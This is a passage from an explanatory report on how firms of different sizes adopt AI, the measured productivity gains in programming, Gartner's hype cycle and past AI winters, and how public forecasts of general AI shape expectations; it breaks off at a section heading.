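Leaving out the constants, the value for a category with 10,000 products and 25 weeks of history is 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21. Four times the history would lower this to 0.11, but four times the products would lower it only to 0.205, because the product term is already just 0.01.

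Amazon's forecasts for a product improved as its history grew, but by less and less. In nearly all categories, adding more products made no visible difference. Other products' records can still be useful. The winner of Makridakis's fifth forecasting competition trained on many Walmart products and shops together and easily beat the classical methods. Going from one product to thousands may help a lot, even though going from thousands to tens of thousands adds almost nothing.

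For the shop, this is fairly good news. It cannot match Amazon's range, but the extra range seems to be worth little, and it can lengthen its own history simply by keeping its records. (Very old weeks may mislead it if its customers have changed.)

Bajari and colleagues also found that Amazon's forecasts became more accurate over the years even after they controlled for the amount of data, which suggests that better models and technology helped. The forecasting method was apparently still limiting accuracy somewhat, even at a company with clean records and good staff. Hanson's claim that the method is rarely the limit is much more plausible for firms that have not yet sorted out their data than for those that have.

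### How many firms use AI

Official statistics show that large firms use AI much more than small ones. The table gives the percentage of firms that reported using it. The overall figures for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, come from its January 2026 release (OECD, 2026). The OECD figures by firm size come from *SME AI adoption gap widens*, a page by ICSB, an international small-business council. The Irish figures come from the CSO, Ireland's statistics office.

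| | Small firms | Medium firms | Large firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD countries, 2023 | 7 | 13.6 | 30.4 | 8.7 |
| OECD countries, 2025 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 52.1 | 20.2 |
| Ireland, 2025 | 17.2 | 28.6 | 57.7 | 20.2 |

Small firms' use of AI more than doubled in two years, but the gap between small and large firms grew from about 23 percentage points to 35. In the European Union, 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7 percent in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The rate ranged from 5.2 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark, so a firm's country can matter as much as its size.

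More recent figures come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026. Among firms with 250 or more employees, 40.7 percent had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 33.5 percent of those with 100 to 249. Below that size, the rate was between 21 and 28 percent. It was slightly higher among firms with one to four employees (23.3 percent) than among those with five to 19.

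Small firms seem to have started catching up only recently. AI use among firms with fewer than 20 employees did not change significantly between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports from the same survey that 24.6 percent of all businesses used AI by early October, up from 17.3 percent the previous November.

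Longer comparisons are unreliable because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. The old question asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which excluded uses such as a manager writing emails with a chatbot. The new one asks about AI used in any business function. On 19 October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, and nobody yet knew how firms would respond to the new term.

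Other sources give much higher rates. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of US businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, but the figure appears to come from customers of the payments company Ramp rather than a random sample. In an OECD survey of 2,018 small and medium-sized firms, described in Inc. Arabia's *61 percent of SMEs use AI but 76 percent remain early-stage adopters*, 61 percent used at least one AI application. The OECD reached these firms through online platforms, so they were more digital than most.

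The size gap is consistent with Hanson's expectation that AI mainly helps firms with a lot of data, but it may have other causes. A company with 1,000 employees can answer yes if a single team uses AI, whereas a firm of three has only three people who might use it. Skills are another likely cause. Euronews (2026) reports that 10.5 percent of EU firms with 50 to 249 employees gave a lack of expertise as a reason for not using AI, while only 5.7 percent gave cost and 6.4 percent gave technical problems such as incompatible systems. Hanson had listed a shortage of skilled staff among the obstacles to prediction.

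### Predicting from records and helping with writing

Most US firms that use generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, want help with office work, whereas Hanson wrote about prediction from a firm's own records. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, summarises a Census Bureau supplement from the winter of 2025–26 in which 85 percent of these firms named writing or editing documents and emails among their main uses. Half named searching for information, 45 percent summarising documents and 13 percent coding.

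A survey of 2,474 graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small-business owners had similar results. *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026) reports that 66 percent used AI for productivity, 64 percent for marketing texts, 55 percent for strategy and 15 percent for coding.

None of these uses requires a dataset. A shopkeeper who wants a letter to a supplier types a prompt, perhaps including an earlier letter as an example, and corrects the result. These uses also need little setup. Tabarrok reports that 64 percent of the firms that had adopted AI had changed nothing about the business in order to use it, and just over 1 percent had hired anyone with AI skills.

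Hanson did not foresee such assistants when he wrote his essay, and his pipe comparison now supports the opposite conclusion. Each use is small, perhaps ten minutes saved on a letter, but a firm of any size can have many such uses, and a subscription costs a few dozen dollars a month. If most of the value lies in many small uses, as Hanson thought, that is now a reason to expect neural networks to have a large total effect.

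Firms still use AI to make predictions from records. The CSO found that data mining, in which a program searches records for patterns, was the most common use of AI in Irish firms of every size. It was used by 10.8 percent of Irish firms, while 9.3 percent used AI to generate language. Across the EU, the most common use was analysing written language, at 11.8 percent, according to The Brussels Times. A firm that sorts its customers' complaints by topic, for example, works from its own records but can use a model trained elsewhere.

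None of these surveys measures how much money each use brings in, so they cannot settle Hanson's claim about where the value lies. They also miss some use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 percent of firms in the Census supplement had adopted AI in a business function, but workers at 23 percent of firms were using it for their tasks. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) puts the share of US workers who used generative AI at work at 41 percent in November 2025, up from 33 percent in August 2024.

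### What firms say they have gained

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found a robust positive link between a firm's commercial performance and the number of functions and tasks in which it used AI. But successful firms also have more money and staff for trying new things, so the link does not show that AI caused their success. Of the firms using AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer functions, most often in sales and marketing.

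Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a study of euro area firms. Firms that made significant use of AI expected faster turnover growth and higher investment than others. They also expected to raise their prices by about 0.85 percentage points more than non-users. These are the firms' own expectations, and those that have just spent heavily on AI have good reason to be optimistic.

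According to Tabarrok, 95.7 percent of firms in the Census supplement said that AI had not affected their number of employees over the previous six months, and the rest were split about evenly between increases and decreases. This is evidence against the very large effects that Hanson doubted, but it is consistent with smaller gains, because an owner who finishes the paperwork an hour earlier need not dismiss anyone.

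### The claim that 95 percent of pilots fail

The best-known figure on returns is much worse. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from MIT NANDA, a project associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, states that 95 percent of organisations get no return on generative AI. News reports and investors often changed this to a claim that 95 percent of AI pilots fail.

The 95 percent figure rests on thin evidence from interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and an analysis of 300 public AI projects. Sixty percent of organisations had evaluated a system built for a particular task, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had put one into use. On those numbers, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot went on to use the system. The 95 percent includes organisations that never tried one.

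MIT NANDA counted such a system as successfully implemented only if users or executives had reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. As BigDATAwire points out, a pilot with modest benefits would therefore count as a failure, and the report barely explains how it arrived at the headline figure. BigDATAwire also mentions concerns about the project's ties to companies that develop technology for AI agents, which the report recommends as the remedy. *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* goes further and finds that the report does not credibly support its conclusions. NANDA itself calls the figures only "directionally accurate".

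The same report is far more favourable to general chatbots. About 83 percent of organisations that piloted one went on to use it, though NANDA adds that these tools mostly help individuals and do little for profits. One corporate lawyer's organisation paid $50,000 for a specialised program to analyse contracts, but the lawyer kept using ChatGPT for drafting because it was easier to steer. Still, the lawyer did not trust ChatGPT with sensitive contracts, because it forgot clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes.

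If the pattern is right, small organisations are at less of a disadvantage than the adoption figures suggest, because the tools that worked most often were cheap ones that anyone can buy. NANDA also found that mid-sized companies were faster than large ones. The best of them went from pilot to full use in about 90 days, while large companies took nine months or more. But these numbers are no more reliable than the 95 percent figure, because they come from so few interviews and there are no accounts to check them against.

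### Programmers' output

Measurements are much better in programming because developers' tools record every change to the code. AI assistants are also most advanced in programming, so the results probably overstate what a shop or clinic would gain.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests before the announcement to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company met its target.

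AI probably caused only part of the rise. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. The researchers' main estimate for April 2026 is a gain of 46 percent. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. Those methods may be too strict, since they exclude any gain that all developers made at the same time.

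The extra changes seem to have been real work, because changes became larger and the share that developers later reversed did not rise. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI program reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent. Starting to use AI raised output by 44 percent in code begun since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older code, which matters to firms with old systems.

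Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the work through to the finished product. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three kinds of AI tool, from automatic completion to agents that work alone.

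| Stage | Increase |
|---|---|
| Changes saved to the code ("commits") | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but people's total use of new apps in the three months after release did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

The gains shrink because each stage needs human work that AI has not sped up as much. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one can hardly make up for a lack of the other. For a single stage where both have equal weight, an assumption made here only to keep the arithmetic simple, the standard formula is:

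output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × review^(−3))^(−1/3)

If code rises to 2.8 times its old level and review stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. If the firm also doubled its reviewing, output would be about 2.3 times its old level.

Hanson's claim that the method is rarely the bottleneck therefore applies well beyond prediction. A powerful new method speeds up one step, and then the steps around it hold the organisation back. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer advises managers to look for where people spend too much time and ask whether AI can help there. But a better method still helps when other steps limit its benefit, and 30 percent more releases is a large gain by the standards of most new technology.

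The GitHub study also leaves out software that organisations write for their own use. If a clinic's receptionist has an AI assistant write a small program to merge two appointment lists, that program will never appear in an app store. Small organisations that could not previously afford a programmer may gain most from such programs, and nobody has measured how much.

Earlier results were worse. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* describes an early 2025 trial by the research group METR, in which experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI on code they knew well, although they believed it had made them faster. METR's later estimates do not reliably show how much developers gain from current tools. The tools have improved a great deal since that trial, but the developers' mistaken belief that they were faster is a good reason to be wary of surveys in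 which firms judge their own gains.

### Does fashion cause overuse?

Managers do apply the pressure that Hanson described. He and colleagues mention that Shopify called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee and that Coinbase fired engineers who had not adopted the tools.

At the company studied, the announcement had little effect. Developers' output rose when they began using AI and grew as they used it more. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Some light users may have complied only in appearance, as Hanson would expect, but productive developers may also have had more use for the tools. Over nine months, the company's spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and the higher figure works out to roughly $19 per pull request. Whether that is good value depends on whether customers want the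 extra features, which the number of pull requests doesn't measure.

MIT NANDA offers weaker evidence that firms choose AI projects for their visibility. Executives asked to divide an imaginary $100 among departments gave sales and marketing between 50 and 70 percent, depending on which of the report's figures one uses. The report says back-office work often brings a better return but is harder to show to a board. One vice-president of procurement at a drug company asked how to justify a tool that helped colleagues work faster without directly raising revenue or cutting costs.

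More than three quarters of small firms did not report using AI in the autumn of 2026, so most can hardly be overusing it. Those that do use it mostly buy ready-made tools, according to the OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026), and can cancel a subscription that turns out to be useless. Hanson had a more expensive kind of waste in mind, in which a specialist spends months on a neural network when a regression would have been good enough. Testing that claim would require a random sample of firms' prediction projects, with the cost of each and the accuracy of a simple method on the same data. The surveys of AI use don't collect these costs or accuracy figures.

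## Hype cycles and the record of AI booms and busts

Hanson thought that fashion drives firms into unsuitable AI projects, and that a boom built on exaggerated hopes has to end. Many managers know a similar idea, the "hype cycle", a curve that the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995 and still uses to advise companies on new technology. If most technologies followed the curve, that would support Hanson's prediction of a bust, but also imply a recovery afterwards.

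### Gartner's curve

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, explain the firm's model, which has five phases:

1. **Technology trigger.** A breakthrough or public demonstration attracts attention, usually before anyone can buy a usable product.
2. **Peak of inflated expectations.** The press speculates about the technology's effects and start-ups multiply, but almost nobody uses it yet.
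3. **Trough of disillusionment.** Early products disappoint, some trials fail publicly, and suppliers merge or close.
4. **Slope of enlightenment.** Suppliers improve their products and firms learn where they are useful. At the start of this phase, often far fewer than 5 percent of potential users have adopted the technology.
5. **Plateau of productivity.** Mainstream firms adopt it, beginning when about 30 percent of the intended users have done so.

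A technology typically takes five to eight years to pass through the hype cycle, though some take two decades. Gartner advises against investing in a technology just because it is fashionable or ignoring one just because it has gone out of fashion.

The chart's horizontal axis shows time. Its vertical axis originally showed visibility, roughly how much people talk about the technology. Gartner relabelled it "expectations" in 2009, according to the firm's account in CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*.

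The hype cycle curve is the sum of two simpler curves. Excitement follows a bell shape, rising as it spreads from person to person and falling as people discover the technology's limits. Maturity follows an S shape, rising slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. If excitement fades before the technology has matured much, the sum has a dip in the middle.

Gartner does not calculate any of this. Its analysts agree among themselves where each technology belongs on the curve. Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, proposed formulas of their own for technologies that grow out of science. They measured excitement by the number of research papers per year and maturity by the number of patents per year. They assumed that interest in a new field spreads like an infection until it runs out of people to infect, which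 makes papers per year a bell curve. They also assumed that patents depend on all the knowledge accumulated so far, so patents per year follow the running total of papers after a delay. If papers peak at 1 and patents level off at 0.5, as in their illustration, the formulas are:

papers(t) = 4e^(−r(t − m)) / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))²

patents(t) = 0.5 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m − d)))

hype(t) = papers(t) + patents(t)

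Here m is the year in which papers peak, r is the speed at which interest spreads, and d is the delay in years before patents follow. If r is 1, m is 5 and d is 6, hype is 1.00 in year 5, 0.13 in year 9 and 0.49 in year 15, which is Gartner's shape. If d is only 1, hype peaks at just over 1.1 and falls to its final level of 0.5 without a trough.

Campani and Vaglio tried the formulas on organic light-emitting diodes, which are now common in phone screens. Papers began to grow rapidly around 1990 and patents around 1995. Papers peaked and patents levelled off, as the model predicts, but the delay between the two was too short to produce a dip. The model adds papers to patents, which have no common unit, so the depth of any trough depends partly on how one scales them. The model shows that reasonable assumptions can produce a hype curve, but not that they usually do.

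### How many technologies follow the curve

Linden and Fenn allow for many exceptions to the standard path. "Fast-track" technologies such as text messaging skip the peak and the trough. "Ghost" technologies work but attract too few users, and others become extinct before they reach the plateau. "Phoenix" technologies, such as artificial intelligence, repeatedly go through enthusiasm and disappointment. Because the model has a name for nearly every path, hardly any single history could count against it, so the useful test is how often technologies follow the standard path.

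In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) followed 46 technologies through Gartner's energy reports from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar cells and a cleaner kind of coal plant), they compared Gartner's placements with counts of news articles and web searches. As a result, they strongly criticised Gartner's method and urged the firm to base it on an explicit mathematical model. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and again found inconsistencies.

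The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), which extended a 2016 analysis by the investor Michael Mullany, gives the most direct estimate of how often technologies follow the hype cycle. Only about a fifth of the technologies went from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. Cloud computing and social media spread without a bust. Six in ten of the technologies that fell into the trough of disappointment did not recover, which, combined with the first figure, implies that only about half entered it.

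*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), by contrast, cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which passed through all five stages of the hype cycle. The results may differ because the studies used different criteria for selecting technologies and for deciding when one had completed a stage.

The Economist's count is also limited by its reliance on Gartner's placements. A technology that disappears from the charts may have failed, or the analysts may have stopped covering it. Technologies can also first appear late in the cycle. The technology writer David Gerard points out that smartphones appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006, apparently without having been at the peak. On balance, the evidence suggests that the full cycle is not the normal path, but the one-fifth figure is rough.

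A technology may follow Gartner's curve exactly, but for reasons other than the ones Gartner gives. In 2026 Tomoya Akiyama and colleagues argued that social dynamics alone can make expectations rise, fall and recover. If they are right, a recovery in enthusiasm would not be evidence that the technology had improved.

### Promises that create obligations

Sociologists who study technology start from the promises people make about it. Early on, nobody can measure how well a technology will eventually work, so investors and officials have to decide based on what others expect. Researchers make promises to get money, and funders turn those promises into requirements and later judge the work against them. The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente called this a promise–requirement cycle.

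*The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) reviews the evidence for this view. Kornelia Konrad found that once enough people share an expectation, they take it for granted, and it gives firms, researchers and governments a common goal. It also creates a protected space in which they can work before there are results. The expectation can collapse if projects contradict it, if a rival technology looks better, or if conditions in financial markets worsen. Floortje Alkemade and Roald Suurs collected several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, and found signs of hype in all three technologies they studied.

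Unlike Gartner's, this account gives no reason to expect a recovery after a bust, and it makes the timing of a bust depend on what people promised and who was paying. A useful technology can therefore lose its funding because its supporters promised more than it could deliver, and a modest one may never have a bust if its supporters promised little. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh Business School argue that Gartner's charts themselves influence when firms invest and how governments set priorities. If buyers delay because Gartner has placed a technology in the trough, their delay contributes to the decline the chart describes.

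### The first AI winter

Historians usually date the first AI winter to between 1974 and 1980, but some of the disappointments came earlier. In 1954 researchers from IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated Russian into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words, and the researchers had carefully chosen the 49 sentences it translated. Newspapers nevertheless wrote about a "bilingual machine", and the US government, which wanted automatic translation of Soviet documents, paid for much more research. Later programs failed on words with several meanings, because choosing the right meaning requires some idea of what the sentence is about. In 1966 an official committee concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. The National Research Council, which had spent about $20 million, then ended its support.

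Research on neural networks also led to disappointment. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented an early network called the perceptron, predicted that it might eventually make decisions and translate languages. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about the limits of such networks. For example, a network with a single layer cannot learn to answer yes only when exactly one of two conditions holds. It answers yes when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, so if either condition alone is enough for a yes, both together are too. A network with more layers can solve this problem, but nobody yet had a practical way to train one. Funding for large neural network projects was hard to find until the mid-1980s, when new work revived interest.

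In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill in 1972 to review the field of AI, partly because of quarrels within the University of Edinburgh's AI department. Lighthill divided AI into the automation of particular tasks, computer models of the brain and behaviour, and the building of robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. In his report, published in 1973, he described some success in the first two areas and called the work on robots a failure. He wrote that discoveries had not "produced the major impact that was then promised" in any part of the field.

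Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". Many AI programs searched through possible sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows extremely fast with their length. If a chess player has 30 possible moves in each position, looking four moves ahead means considering 810,000 sequences, and looking eight ahead means considering 656 billion. Programmers could shorten the search by building in detailed knowledge of the problem, but they could enter enough of it by hand only for narrow tasks. The AI pioneer John McCarthy, who debated Lighthill on television, later replied that the field had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. This was true, but it did not answer the criticism, because researchers had not solved the problem.

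The British government then stopped supporting AI research at most universities. Work continued at only a few, including Edinburgh and Sussex, and large-scale funding did not return until 1983.

The main funder in the United States was the defence research agency now called DARPA. For much of the 1960s it gave leading researchers millions of dollars to spend almost as they liked. A 1969 law required it to support research with a direct military purpose, so researchers had to promise useful products soon. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec recalled that colleagues who had promised too much felt they "couldn't in their next proposal promise less than in the first one". Van Lente later described a very similar cycle. DARPA believed that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had promised a system that could take spoken commands from a pilot. Their system understood speech only if the words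 came in a particular order, and in 1974 DARPA cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year.

The historian Thomas Haigh disputes that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. The main American society for AI researchers had 1,241 members in 1973, when Lighthill's report appeared, and about 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership doesn't measure research funding, so this growth doesn't contradict the funding cuts. But it suggests that the cuts hit certain large projects and British universities much harder than the field as a whole.

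### Expert systems and Lisp machines

The next boom came from expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from the knowledge of human specialists. One of them, XCON, saved the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million over six years. By 1985 companies around the world were spending more than a billion dollars a year on AI. A new industry sold them software and Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers preferred.

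At a conference in 1984, Roger Schank and Drew McDermott, who had both worked in AI in the 1970s, warned that enthusiasm for the field was out of control. They described a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers would spread to the press and then lead to funding cuts. The term "AI winter" came from this discussion.

The Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987, mainly because of price. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could by then run Lisp programs well, so customers no longer needed a special machine. An industry worth half a billion dollars largely disappeared within a year. Expert systems had deeper problems. They could not learn, people had to update their rules by hand, and they could make absurd mistakes when a case did not fit the rules. By the early 1990s even XCON had become too expensive to maintain. Linden and Fenn list expert systems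 among the technologies that survived only in niches.

Public funding followed a similar course. In 1983 the US government began the Strategic Computing Initiative, in response to a Japanese programme to build a new generation of computers. The initiative spent about a billion dollars over ten years trying to build a machine that could see, hear, speak and think like a human. By the late 1980s the project was clearly going to fall far short. Jack Schwarz, who took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987, cut its AI research heavily because he wanted to concentrate on the most promising technologies and did not think AI was "the next wave". DARPA was also wary of neural networks, which had just come back into fashion. It had experts study them in 1987 and 1988, and they gave a cautious assessment.

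Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026; roughly, "We studied 914 AI companies and came to a new understanding of bubbles") reports that attendance at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence fell 74 percent, from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. The 1986 conference was held at the peak of commercial interest, so the drop probably overstates the loss of researchers. But this time companies, government money and people all left the field together. Symbolics, the best-known maker of Lisp machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1993, and its assets later sold for about $535,000.

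The Strategic Computing Initiative nevertheless produced valuable technology. One of its programs, introduced in 1991, planned the transport of troops and supplies. By one account, it had saved as much money by 1995 as DARPA had spent on AI in the previous 30 years. Later driverless cars built on the initiative's work on an autonomous land vehicle. Commercial speech recognition, a $4 billion market by 2001, used methods from the Carnegie Mellon work that had disappointed DARPA in the 1970s.

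### Many cycles at once

Charts of AI's history usually show a single line that rises and falls. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, collected 16 such charts, put them on a common scale from −10 to +10 and combined them. The charts generally show the years from 1995 to 2010 as a winter. But research on the Semantic Web, a plan to label information on web pages so that programs could reason about it, boomed between 2000 and 2010. None of the charts mentions this research, and the standard classification of computer science puts it under information systems rather than AI. Whether those years count as a winter therefore depends partly on how one defines AI.

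Pitkäranta and Hyvönen conclude that AI's history consists of many overlapping hype cycles. Software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, have had several. In 1996 a researcher warned that companies which did not invest in agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri", and admitted three years later that the expectations had been too high. Agents based on language models are now popular again. Gartner (2026) reports that 17 percent of organisations have deployed them and more than 60 percent expect to within two years. Gartner also expects organisations to cancel more than 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027.

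Investment shows the same overlapping pattern. Beating, a media account on the messaging service WeChat whose article appeared on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, built a database of 914 companies and 1,742 funding rounds and valuations from 4,899 sources. It used industry rankings, stock exchange lists and records of failed firms to find companies that had mattered in each of 15 waves of AI. Small companies that closed quietly are therefore likely to be missing, so the database is more useful for following well-known themes than for estimating the total number of failures.

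Funding for individual themes often fell sharply. Computer vision funding peaked in 2020 and fell 67 percent over the next two years, and funding for AI in healthcare fell 75 percent after its peak in 2021. Software for automating office work raised $5.1 billion in 2021, then averaged less than $0.7 billion a year over the next two years. Beating could compare a theme's funding with the previous year's in 84 cases, and in 14 of them it had fallen by more than half.

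At the same time, money poured into other themes, and some that had collapsed recovered. The table gives funding in billions of 2025 dollars.

| Theme | Earlier year | January to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | 1.7 (2023) | 18.7 |
| AI chips | 0.9 (2023) | 15.4 |
| Drug discovery with AI | 0.1 (2022) | 8.9 |
| Developers of leading general models | 1.1 (2022) | 294.2 |

Self-driving vehicle companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021, during a boom that was followed within five years by a bust and a larger boom. The recovery did not help most of the companies from the first boom. Cruise, the best-funded company between 2016 and 2021, received 23 percent of the money in that period, while Waymo received 68 percent between 2024 and 2026.

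Beating concludes that investors pull out of individual AI themes but have not pulled out of AI as a whole since the late 1980s. It supports this with totals from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics. Private investment in AI was $145.4 billion in 2021, $104.3 billion in 2023 and $344.7 billion in 2025. The largest fall in any year since 2013 was 22 percent, in 2022. The Index's 2023 edition had put that fall at about 27 percent, but even that is far smaller than the fall in investment in the worst-hit themes.

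These totals support a narrower claim than Beating's. They start in 2013, so they cannot show what investors did in the 1990s or 2000s. They also leave out public research grants, which were central to both winters. Their coverage of private money is also uneven. The index attributes only 3.6 percent of 2025 investment, or about $12 billion, to China, while a Chinese database counts 150.4 billion yuan, roughly $21 billion. Beating explains that the index mostly omits state funds and money raised by publicly traded companies.

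Start-ups whose area has fallen out of favour can struggle to raise money even in a record year for AI investment. If an investor moves from face recognition to chatbots, the money still counts as AI investment, although the two have different products and customers. A few very large investments can also keep the total high while most companies struggle to raise anything.

### Predicting from the pattern

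Gartner says that its 1999 chart for e-business correctly predicted the dot-com crash. But Gartner has published many charts, and some were bound to be right, so one success is weak evidence. Generative AI provides a more recent test. By August 2024 Gartner had placed it past the peak and on its way down, and Fortune (2024) warned that investment could dry up and start-ups could fail. In Beating's data, the developers of leading general models raised $29.9 billion in 2024, $93.1 billion in 2025 and more than three times the 2025 amount in the first eleven months of 2026. Anyone who used the chart to predict a fall in funding over those two years was badly wrong. Gartner can reply that its curve describes expectations, not investment, and many firms were indeed disappointed with their first projects.

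History suggests that an investment theme that attracts a lot of money quickly has a substantial chance of losing most of it within a few years, and that one that has crashed is somewhat more likely to stay down than to recover, if The Economist's estimate is right. Neither the hype-cycle curve nor the record of AI reliably predicts when a crash or recovery will come. Two AI winters are too few to establish a regular interval, and funding has changed since then, with the current boom depending much more on private investors and large companies than on DARPA.

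A bust is even weaker evidence of whether a technology works. Railway shares crashed in 19th-century Britain, and 135 large internet companies failed after the crash of 2000, but the tracks and fibre-optic cables remained useful. In AI, Lighthill found chess programs no better than amateurs, but one beat the world champion in 1997, and neural networks survived two periods of little funding. Other technologies, such as expert systems, lost their funding largely because they did not work well enough. One has to look at the technical record to tell these cases apart.

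A bust could even help organisations with little money if it happened because language models had become as cheap and interchangeable as the workstations that replaced Lisp machines.

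## How prominent claims shape expectations of general AI

The largest promises in AI concern general AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. A founder or researcher names a date for it, journalists repeat the date, and investors, officials and voters may then change what they expect. Researchers have run several experiments on how the public reacts to such forecasts, but they know much less about how investors and officials react.

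### From the speaker to the headline

In January 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the World Economic Forum that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". A few weeks earlier, Elon Musk had expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Journalists sometimes challenge such claims. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quoted both predictions and contrasted them with a survey in which the average expert expected slower progress.

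Reports can also misstate expert forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists and successful forecasters, asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that a scenario of rapid progress by 2030 matched reality best. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute's report at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

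The two statements can differ a great deal. The average answer is 23 percent if every panellist is sure that 2030 will be a borderline case, in which 23 of 100 colleagues choose "rapid". It is also 23 percent if every panellist sees a 23 percent chance of changes so dramatic that the whole panel would choose "rapid", and is sure that no one would choose it otherwise, so readers cannot distinguish the two cases from the answers alone.

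Some panellists used company claims as evidence. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous maths problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Panellists who thought AI would soon help to solve such a problem often cited this remark, while those who thought it unlikely mostly ignored it or dismissed it as company talk. The remark may not have changed anyone's mind, since optimists could have looked for a statement that supported them. The optimists turned out to be right about the speed, as an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. That problem is on the list but is not the one Hassabis meant.

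The case for a link between forecasts and investors' decisions is mostly theoretical. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that AGI attracts money for so long because its promises concern a future too vague and distant for anyone to check them. This explanation fits talk of a transformed civilisation better than the forecasts of Amodei and Musk, who both named years. The paper examines what AI leaders said rather than how investors decided, so it cannot show who believed them.

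Sceptics' predictions are also hard to disprove when they give no firm date. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* calls an AI bubble highly probable but says it might burst in six months, in three years or at some other time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took a bigger risk in January 2018 by publishing a list of dated predictions. Each gave a date before which something would not happen, a date by which it would, or both. "Not in my lifetime" meant not before 2050. His yearly reviews, including *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020), mark which predictions have already proved right or wrong.

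*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that between 2022 and 2023, support for regulating AI rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republican local officials and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. It is hard to say why. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the officials may have been reacting to a product they had tried rather than to anyone's forecast.

### Do forecasts change people's minds?

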